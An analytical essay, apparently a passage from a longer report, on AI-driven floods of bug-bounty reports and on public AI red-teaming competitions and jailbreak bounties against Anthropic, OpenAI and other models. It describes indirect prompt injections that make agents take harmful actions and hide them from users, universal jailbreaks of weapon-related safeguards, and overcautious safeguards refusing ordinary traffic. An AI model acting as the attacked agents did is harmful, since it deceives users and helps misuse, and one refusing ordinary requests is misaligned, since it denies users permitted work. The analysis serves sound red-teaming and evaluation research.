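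According to the French technology site Clubic, volunteers spent between 30 minutes and three hours checking each false report. At a 15% confirmation rate, that means 3 to 17 hours spent on false reports for each real vulnerability, and at 5% it means 10 to 57 hours. Stenberg told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that bad reports had once been easy to recognize, but the new ones were long, detailed and seemed plausible at first.

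The bounties themselves cost curl nothing. The Internet Bug Bounty paid the hunters, and according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, curl received 20% of the money for each flaw. The program ended on January 31, 2026, because of the work of handling reports. By then it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Curl was unusual, as other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as those of Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year.

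Ending the rewards stopped the reports only briefly. The project moved to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March, still without bounties. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg wrote that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now used AI to some degree. In his *Daniel's week* message of April 11, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

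*curl on OSS-Scanner* records that the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as in nearly seven years of paying bounties. Better AI tools can probably explain this jump, which can hardly be due to the lack of a bounty.

Good reports also take time. curl's maintainers announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that they would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, so someone who found a flaw in early July had to wait a month to report it. A curl policy that took effect in October lets people report flaws below high severity publicly on GitHub. More people can then help assess them, but attackers can also read about a flaw before users have the fix.

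In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. Only 11% were valid vulnerability reports, below curl's average for 2026, but 91% identified something to fix. The maintainers had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low rate.

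### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026) explains in the program's policy that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. Clubic instead emphasizes that submissions surged without improving in quality.

HackerOne's explanation fits the program's rules better. The fund paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so the project's maintainers had to deal with false reports first. Hunters received 80% of each reward and projects 20%, so a project received nothing for time spent on a false report.

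HackerOne promised to process existing submissions while it reconsidered the program's structure and incentives. In early June, the latest version of the policy still included the pause. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, also paused its bounties because of the loss of funding, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

### Total and valid reports in 2026

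HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year, to a record in March 2026, while the share it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there were now 176, of which about 44 were confirmed as exploitable, up from 25, and 132 were not, up from 75. The unconfirmed 75% is not comparable with the earlier invalid shares, because it may include duplicates and minor but genuine problems.

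Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations, reported in November in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the platform's volume kept rising. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, by the Cointelegraph journalist Felix Ng (2026), gives figures from Immunefi and HackenProof, two platforms that specialize in cryptocurrency.

| Platform or program | Period | All reports | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
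| HackerOne | Year to March 2026 | Up 76% | About 25% of the total, so also up about 76% |
| HackerOne | July–September 2026 | Up 130% on a year earlier | No figure |
| Immunefi | January–September 2026 | Up 136% on a year earlier | No figure |
| HackenProof | July–September 2026 | About 6,100 a month, 2.4 times the December figure | No figure |
| Elastic | January–June 2026 | Over 1,390, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined | No figure |

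Lee says the ratio of good reports to noise is improving, but he doesn't give the ratio. He also says the surge was larger in public programs than in private ones. Programs covering open-source code had even higher submission rates, partly because several hunters run AI scanners on the same code and report the same flaws.

### Which remedies keep newcomers out?

A minimum reputation score excludes newcomers most directly. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, Node.js began to require a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a hunter's past reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers without a score could at first send a limited number of reports. Since February 19, they have had to contact the security team through Slack instead. Triage was still a large job in August, when the newsletter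 Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) described a Node.js maintainer's load of 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them written by AI.

Identity checks are easier on newcomers, who can pass them on their first day. HackerOne introduced them in the third quarter of 2026 for anyone submitting to a bounty program, while its disclosure programs remain open to all. The checks exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are, and make it harder to escape a ban or a report limit by opening another account.

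Since October, HackerOne has also given customers more control over submission thresholds and the volume of reports to public programs. Limiting how many reports each hunter can send does little harm to newcomers, who usually have few to send. A limit on the whole program could harm them more, because a flood of poor reports might fill the quota before a good one arrives.

Automated triage reduces the cost of handling reports without excluding any hunters in advance. HackerOne's AI agents process almost half of all reports and close clear cases of spam, duplicates and other unusable reports. A person reviews an automatic closure if the hunter comments on it. Elastic's system costs about $2 a report and matched human decisions in 85% of 764 past cases, though the human decisions may sometimes have been wrong. A person still makes the final decision on every report that reaches Elastic's system.

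If such a system cut the web shop's cost to $10 a report, including five minutes of an engineer's time, the best crowd size would rise from 160 novices to about 360. This assumes that the system never rejects a real bug. Elastic's system requires stronger evidence for types of flaw that the company has rarely accepted, and HackerOne's routing favors experienced hunters over new accounts that rely solely on automated tools. An unknown hunter who reports an unusual flaw could therefore find it harder to get the report accepted, even though such flaws are a main reason to recruit newcomers.

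Charging hunters to submit reports deters spam, but it also deters people who are unsure of their findings. In October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana network, began requiring hunters to destroy one SOL, the network's cryptocurrency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. Hunters lose it even if the report is a duplicate. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because it would be a burden to administer and keep out some people with real findings. Laszka and colleagues made a similar objection to an older proposal that testers pay the cost of processing their reports.

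If the web shop charged hunters its full triage cost of $75 per report, a hunter would submit only if she thought she had at least a 15% chance of winning the $500 bounty. But a new bug brings the shop a net $1,500, so it benefits from reading any report with more than a 5% chance of describing one. The fee would turn away reports with a chance between 5% and 15%, and newcomers probably send more of these than veterans do. Refunding the fee for duplicates would help, because a newcomer can't tell what others have already reported.

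An organization can also demand more proof. Clubic reports that Google's open-source program now requires hunters to reproduce a flaw with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, or to have a fix already merged into the project. Newcomers can meet this standard without a reputation, but it favors people who can write patches. It also favors flaws that a fuzzer can trigger, so the shop's invoice flaw would be harder to prove this way.

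A program that wants newcomers could combine identity checks with a few trial reports for each new person. Node.js's original rule allowed trial reports, but they are hard to sustain if one person can open many accounts. HackerOne introduced identity checks months after Node.js withdrew the trial reports, so the project could now try them again at less risk.

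## Who succeeds in public AI red-teaming competitions?

A public AI red-teaming competition is like a bug bounty program with a fixed list of targets and a closing date. The organizer sets up AI systems, lists outcomes they must not produce, and pays people who get the systems to produce them. The largest recent competitions have tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as a calendar, an online checkout or a patient database.

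Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public AI red-teaming competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent a job, simulated tools, some rules and a forbidden outcome. In one, the forbidden outcome was a medical clerk revealing another patient's records. In another, it was a sales agent knowingly selling insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. Participants could attack 22 models, which appeared under code names to hide which company had made them.

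An automatic judge checked each submission first. Depending on the scenario, this was a program that looked at which tools the agent had used, a vote among three AI models, or both. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute. The judges wrongly accepted some submissions, including one in which an agent told not to speak French had repeated the word "week-end" 100 times. Zou and colleagues found such errors in a subset they checked by hand but don't give an error rate.

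### What the prizes rewarded

Under the rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, each participant earned credit only once for each combination of model and scenario. Participants couldn't use automated tools or share their successes, but they could try the same idea on every model in every scenario.

Of the $171,800 in prizes, $131,000 (76%) depended on how many breaks people made. Another $25,800 was for being the first to break a model in all of a round's scenarios, and $5,000 was for newcomers' first successes. The remaining $10,000 was for catching agents refusing harmless requests. This last prize was the only one that required all of a participant's entries to differ meaningfully from one another, even if they involved different models or scenarios.

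### The top of the leaderboard

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in the agent challenge and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They broke every model repeatedly and every scenario at least once. Zou and colleagues don't report how these successes were distributed among participants, but Gray Swan (2025) published results for the top ten. These ten people, about 0.5% of the participants, made 8,955 credited breaks, or at least 14% of all successes. Only 161 people won any prize money, and the top ten won about $53,700, or 31% of it.

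The top five tied at 924 breaks. The 44 scenarios and 22 models made at most 968 combinations to break, and 924 may have been the highest possible score because two of the models joined late. Each of the five therefore broke at least 95% of the combinations alone. The rest of the crowd could have added at most 44 combinations to any one leader's list, although they may have found other ways to break the same ones.

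The 62,000 successes support opening a competition to everyone if the organizer can't tell in advance who the leaders will be, but they don't show that a large crowd broke more targets than a few people would have.

Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles one competitor, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who started for fun. In almost a year, he entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform and earned $10,000, or less than $10 for each. One person can't represent the whole crowd, but in the contest model of Gersbach and colleagues, a large crowd works best if it includes people like him, who will search for very little money.

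### Fifty people with most of the successes

A later Gray Swan competition provides better figures on the spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. Attackers controlled only part of an email, webpage, file or other content that the agent read. To succeed, they had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from its user. The competition had 41 scenarios, but the results exclude four from a pilot round.

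After removing exact repeats, the researchers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. That is a success rate of 12.8% per submission but only 3.2% per attempt. Participants saw how the agent had responded before deciding whether to submit, so the 12.8% partly measures how well they could recognize a success. The per-attempt rate is close to the 3.5% in the agent challenge. (Zou and colleagues also give an average of 12.7% in one table. As a share of all attempts, that would mean about 228,000 successes, so they must have calculated it differently.)

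The top 50 participants, or 11% of the total, made about 88% of the successes. They averaged about 152 each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. Findings were much less concentrated in ordinary bounty programs, where the top fifth of hunters earned 64% of the bounties.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the pattern to a small number of skilled participants. But the top 50 also made about 88% of the attempts. If the same people had the most successes and the most attempts, they succeeded no more often per attempt than anyone else. They may have been more skilled but chosen harder targets. Still, persistence explains the totals at least as well as skill does.

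### Easy targets and hard ones

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest and highest rates among the models. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The comparison between models is more reliable, because most faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher attack success rates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses the differences between models and notes that more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

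A success against a hard target is also more informative than one against an easy target, a difference that is lost when a leaderboard counts them equally. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

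Fewer players solved the harder tasks in a contest that HackerOne ran with the training platform Hack The Box over ten days in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analyzed the contest's logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. In 11 tasks, players had to make AI systems reveal protected data or misjudge a case. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were counted as active because they solved at least one task. About 98% of the active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last, but these figures leave out anyone who tried and solved nothing. Among all who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

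Almost everyone who solved the last task also solved all the others. The published counts imply that 123 people solved the other ten tasks, and 72 of them (59%) also solved the last one. Of the remaining 94 active players, 47 tried the last task and only two solved it. This suggests a difference in skill, although players who finished everything else may also have had more time.

Even so, the last task didn't require a large crowd. A random group of five active players would have about an 88% chance of including someone who solved it, and a group of ten would have about a 99% chance. A large crowd matters more when only one person in 100 can beat the target, as in the earlier example of the all-round novices.

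Claude Opus 4.5 may have presented some targets like that, since participants broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of 324 per scenario. The other 24 scenarios may have been safe, or they may have needed a different attacker. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it faced in a replica of this competition, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them.

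### Two earlier crowds

Anthropic saw a similar concentration of activity several years earlier. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on the company's early models, with about 50 workers making roughly 80% of them. The researchers also found that some workers were much more effective than others, so persistence wasn't the only difference.

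Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whatever they found. Some saved time by reusing one sentence and changing a word or two for each attack. Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack that appeared in none of the 38,961 entries. Although the models had been trained on some code, nobody in the crowd had tried to get them to write harmful code, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.

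The crowd's successes were also hard to verify. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but when three reviewers and the original attacker rated the same 1,000 conversations, their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. Later competitions avoid much of this problem by defining the forbidden outcome in advance.

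At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. They held 17,469 conversations but made only 2,702 submissions, or 1.2 per person. ITPro Today reports that 76% of submissions that tried to elicit faulty math succeeded, compared with 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. These figures are totals and don't show how results varied among participants. The fixed slots would have prevented anyone from building as large a lead as the top participants did in the month-long Gray Swan challenge.

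### When are two failures the same?

All three recent contests recorded far more successes than they had targets. In the table, a target is one scenario on one model, except in the HackerOne contest, where it is one task.

| Competition | Successes | Targets available | Successes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan agent challenge | 62,137 | At most 968 | At least 64 |
| Indirect prompt-injection competition | 8,648 | At most 457 | At least 19 |
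| HackerOne and Hack The Box | 1,772 | 11 | 161 |

Several successes on one target could be several discoveries or the same one repeated. For example, a participant might get a web shop's AI support agent to refund sandals she never bought, then change "sandals" to "boots" and get another refund. Dziemian and colleagues would have kept both, because they removed a repeat only if it used identical text against the same model in the same scenario. They acknowledge that some participants used a single strategy in many attempts, but they left these repeats in because they weren't sure how to remove them.

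The number of distinct attacks depends heavily on how the researchers group them. They used AI models to describe the strategies in each attempt, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the researchers reduced to 27 strategies (25 in the appendix). An attempt used four of these strategies on average. The same record could therefore be counted as about 1,000 kinds of attack or 27, and neither figure shows how many were new to the field. Zou and colleagues also mapped attacks into clusters, but they don't give a total number of distinct methods.

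A search for near-copies found five families of attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. The largest family had 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one participant. Three other families also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The four single-participant families produced 98 successes in total, perhaps from only four ideas.

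The agent challenge's scoring allowed a participant to earn credit for the same idea even more times. Zou and colleagues describe one attack template that worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on each of two others. If those percentages apply to all 44 scenarios, a participant could have earned about 96 credits with that template. She would have had little reason to look for another idea until it stopped working.

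In ordinary software, an organization can usually tell whether two reports describe the same flaw by checking whether one fix resolves both. This test is harder to apply to an AI model, which has no single line of code to correct. A developer could train the model to resist one attack and then test which others stop working, but the result would depend on the training method as well as the attacks.

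The overlap method for estimating undiscovered bugs also doesn't work without an agreed way to match failures. Suppose an organizer splits a crowd in half and both halves use all 27 strategies. If the organizer matches failures by strategy, the overlap is complete and the estimate of undiscovered failures is zero. If the organizer matches them by exact wording, the halves may not overlap at all, and the estimate then has no upper limit.

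Organizers can reward unusual findings instead of volume. CSET reports that participants in a later DEF CON challenge looked for major flaws missing from the model's published documentation, and that the grand prize was for the best single submission. Judges must then decide what is new, which is slower than counting. Gray Swan could test this approach at a larger scale in the $300,000 challenge it announced in its *Latest News* on October 20, 2026.

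### Did discoveries slow down?

In the indirect prompt-injection competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model. In the HackerOne contest, most solves came in the first 48 hours, after which the total leveled off. The agent challenge's published results give only totals, so they can't show a trend.

The HackerOne and Gray Swan results differ largely because the organizers counted different things. A HackerOne player could solve each task only once, so the total had to level off as players ran out of tasks. In the Gray Swan competition, the models' weaknesses remained throughout, and the researchers counted every successful attack with new wording. A bug bounty program pays for a flaw once and then fixes it, so its curve of findings isn't comparable with theirs either.

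Successful attacks can keep accumulating after every scenario has been broken. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,670 times, but it had only 37 scenarios. Once all 37 had been broken, further successes could only repeat a break in one of them. For some models, the success rate even rose after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them.

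Chance also produces repeated successes. An AI model can respond differently to the same text, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. If an attack works 3% of the time, someone who tries 100 slightly different wordings will succeed about three times without learning anything new.

### Models that join late

When a model enters a competition late, participants have already practiced on the others. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable. Participants make 1,000 failed attempts on the first while learning what works, then succeed in 5% of the next 2,000, for an overall success rate of 3.3%. They attack the second model only after this practice and succeed in 5% of attempts from the start, so it looks 50% more vulnerable than the first.

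Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate against OpenAI's o3, which joined near the end of the agent challenge. o3 still had the sixth-lowest rate of the 22 models, at 2.5%, but its rate is based on about 14,000 attempts, compared with more than 60,000 for most of the others.

GPT-5.1 joined the indirect prompt-injection competition at the start of its second main round, so its published rate covers only that round, while the other models' rates cover both. Comparing all 13 models on second-round attempts alone would be fairer, although attackers would still have had more practice on the other models.

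## Do crowds beat small expert teams at breaking AI safeguards?

A crowd could be better than a small expert team at finding one serious failure in an AI safeguard but worse at finding many of its weaknesses, or the reverse. One serious failure is enough for a developer deciding whether to trust the safeguard, because it shows that someone can break it. To repair the safeguard, the developer needs to know as many of its weaknesses as possible.

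For the first job, suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of breaking the safeguard. The earlier formula for finding a bug then simplifies to

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each ordinary participant has a 1% chance of success, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one success, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. Five experts with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success. Matching the five experts would take 53 ordinary participants, and matching the crowd of 300 would take 29 experts.

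The formula again assumes independence. This is doubtful for a new safeguard, because nobody knows how strong it is and each failure to break it suggests it is strong. Suppose half of all safeguards are unbreakable, and each person's chance of breaking any of the others is twice as high. The average chances are still 1% and 10%, but the 300 ordinary participants now succeed only 50% of the time and the five experts 34%. The crowd's success rate falls more because adding people doesn't help against a safeguard none of them can break.

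For the second job, the same calculation applies to each kind of failure separately, and the results add up as they did for the web shop's bugs. Bounty rules often favor one job. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, with no guaranteed payment for a second. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, so people have a reason to keep looking after the first success.

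### Anthropic's two crowds

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check what users send to Claude and what it writes back, and block forbidden material such as help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for invited participants. An Anthropic web page with the same title (2025) gives the results of a public challenge that followed, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds details about the people who finished it.

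| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | 405 people, almost all chosen from 800 applicants | Anyone |
| People counted | 183 with at least 15 queries and three blocked attempts | 339 who passed the first question |
| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons, arranged as levels |
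| System | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic | Later classifiers, trained on chemical weapons |
| Detail required | Half the score of an unguarded model | A fixed score, 42–91% of an unguarded model's average |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | An automatic grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered | $10,000 for the first to pass all levels, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
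| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The invited participants sent 113 reports, of which 85 remained after Sharma and colleagues removed invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. Nine of the 85 reports answered more than six questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

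In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One of them, a team of two people, used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

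The open crowd found one universal jailbreak and the selected crowd found none, but chance could easily explain the difference. If each of the 183 active invitees had a 1 in 339 chance of success, the group would find none 58% of the time. If success depended on total hours rather than the number of people, the chance of finding none would be 28%.

The systems also differed too much for a fair comparison. The safeguard in the earlier bounty refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it should have been harder to get past than one people could use. By the time of the public challenge, Anthropic had developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the challenge also got more feedback and could read the paper on the earlier bounty before they started. But they had much less time, and for most questions their answers had to contain more than half the detail an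 unguarded model would give. Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day.

Both groups were crowds, so neither result shows what a small expert team would have done. The invitees included professors and experienced red-teamers, but also newcomers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summarized the invited and public tests as a single bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, which hides the difference between the two tests.

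One invited report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system rather than on a weakness in the classifiers. Excluding it makes sense when testing the classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit either kind of flaw.

### Many people or many hours each

The four successful entrants in the public challenge needed an estimated 33 hours or more each, and 50 on average. The 339 people counted averaged about 11 hours. If each of them had worked for exactly the average time, the total would have been the same, but probably nobody would have finished.

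The chance p in the formula therefore depends on how long each person works, and adding people who leave after an afternoon may not help. A large crowd helps with a task like this mainly because it is more likely to include a few people who will spend a full working week on it. An organization could also get those hours by paying five experts for a week each.

These hours are rough estimates. For the invited bounty, Sharma and colleagues derived them from usage logs and calibrated the method against participants' self-reported hours. Participants may have overstated how long they worked.

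### Do partial failures matter?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the invited bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. Their simplified model, based on the most successful participant, assumes an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process.

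In that model, the attacker works alone. Across the whole crowd, at least four reports answered the hardest question in half the detail of an unguarded model, and more than 30 did so for the easiest. Together, the invitees answered all ten questions to that standard, although no single report did. An attacker who collected jailbreaks from several people could therefore have got further than any participant. How much further is unclear, because many of the answers that met the standard were less useful than their scores suggest.

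Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from an AI model. For those threats, partial failures and coverage matter more.

### Later rounds and the experts outside them

Anthropic next ran an invite-only round with an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic said that by May 2025, bounties and other red-teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which it could fix.

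Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare bounty results for four versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
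| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for the four |
| Single classifier reading whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the one |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average for the five |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

High-risk attacks per query fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce at most one high-risk attack about 48% of the time, so there is little evidence that the production system is stronger than the two-stage one. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with grading guides.

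The most direct evidence on crowds and experts comes from tests of the two-stage system. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

This is evidence that experts are better at finding a single serious failure, because both groups attacked the same system. But Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many experts there were, how long they worked, what they cost or how much they knew about the system. The difference could be due to automated tools as easily as to skill. The footnote also doesn't list what each group found, so we can't tell which group covered more kinds of failure.

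### What government testers have found

A small red team led by Xander Davies at the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies reported in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had broken every leading system it tested. Some jailbreaks took ten minutes and others seven hours.

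Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time also varies by topic. Davies put it at about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

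The published times, six or seven hours for the institute's testers and 33 hours or more for the public challenge, may measure different things. If five people worked together for six hours, they used 30 hours of labor, close to the fastest finisher's 33. The institute's testers can also reuse tools and experience from earlier tests, and the total may not include the time spent building those.

The institute's testers sometimes have access that no public crowd gets. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers' work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent involved deep, non-public access, including to versions of the models without the usual safety training. Testers can see how such a version answers a question before they try to get the same answer from the guarded one.

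Small expert teams can find more than a few familiar weaknesses. The AI Security Institute says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. But nobody has published a comparison of the institute's findings with those from a bounty on the same system, so this doesn't show that small teams cover more than a crowd would.

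### OpenAI's invited biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for selected people on questions about biological threats, but it has mostly published the rules.

| Bounty | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Ten, biological and chemical | $25,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ten, biological and chemical | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five, biological | $25,000 |
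| Ongoing private program, July 2026 | A set challenge on biological safety | $50,000 |

The first two bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several jailbreaks. For the main prize, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that worked on every question from a new chat. That is stricter than Anthropic's standard, which allows a general strategy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five, which should make the prize easier to win if the questions and safeguards are equally hard.

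None of these announcements reports how many people took part, how many hours they worked or whether anyone won. Participants can't supply this information because they sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers their findings. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the $25,000 prize, perhaps because nobody had won it or because OpenAI had come to value a universal jailbreak more highly.

Secrecy is reasonable when a report could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI could still publish the number of people, hours and successes without describing any attack, as Anthropic did. Until it does, a comparison of published results will be biased towards the organizations and tests with the most public data.

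### Getting an answer without understanding it

Someone can be very good at getting past a safeguard but know too little biology or chemistry to tell whether the AI's answer would work. An organizer that recruits for jailbreaking skill therefore has to supply that knowledge another way.

Anthropic graded answers automatically by comparing them with guides based on what an unguarded model had written. But when Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring reports themselves, they found many answers that included expected terms without the context someone would need to act on them. Participants had mostly learned to exploit the grading, so some apparent safeguard failures came from flaws in the test.

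Similarly, the entrant with the borderline jailbreak in the public challenge had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. Someone who already knows part of the answer gains less from the model and is not the novice Anthropic most wants to stop.

On average, answers that passed in the public challenge earned 69% of an unguarded model's total score. Anthropic takes this as evidence that jailbreaks tend to make a model less useful and describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 points to 4.4. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, as Anthropic notes, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have obtained.

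Graders can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, a small share that could still include the rare failure a test is meant to find.

An organizer could have a crowd try to break the safeguards and specialists judge the results. Torvalds similarly distinguished the person who finds a bug from the one who understands it. But the 85 reports in the invited bounty could contain up to 850 answers, which would take specialists 425 hours to read at half an hour each. An automatic grader could sort the answers first, if specialists also checked a sample of those it rejected.

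### Do red-teamers' backgrounds matter?

Little direct evidence compares crowds with small expert teams. Applicants to Anthropic's invited bounty said whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it part-time or hunted bugs full-time. Most invitees had some experience, but Sharma and colleagues report results only for the group as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the full-time hunters did better or found different failures.

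The selection process may also have reduced the variety of participants. Anthropic had an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, score applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. This probably removed people who would have contributed nothing, but it could also have removed skilled people whose unusual approaches received low scores.

Earlier evidence suggests that testers' backgrounds have some effect on which attacks they find, since Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that the crowdworkers studied by Ganguli and colleagues had missed. But the two groups also had different instructions and incentives.

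Testers at CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent by combining knowledge of ordinary software security and AI agents. Burges Salmon reports that their demonstration attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Someone who knew only one of the two fields might have missed the flaws. This supports having both kinds of knowledge, but a carefully chosen small team can have both.

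Anthropic could learn more from records it probably already has. After adjusting for hours worked, it could compare invitees' experience levels and application scores with the questions they answered and the kinds of failure they reported. Testing whether background affects what people flag would be even easier. Groups such as biologists, security researchers and people with neither background could independently rate the same answers.

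### An equal-budget experiment

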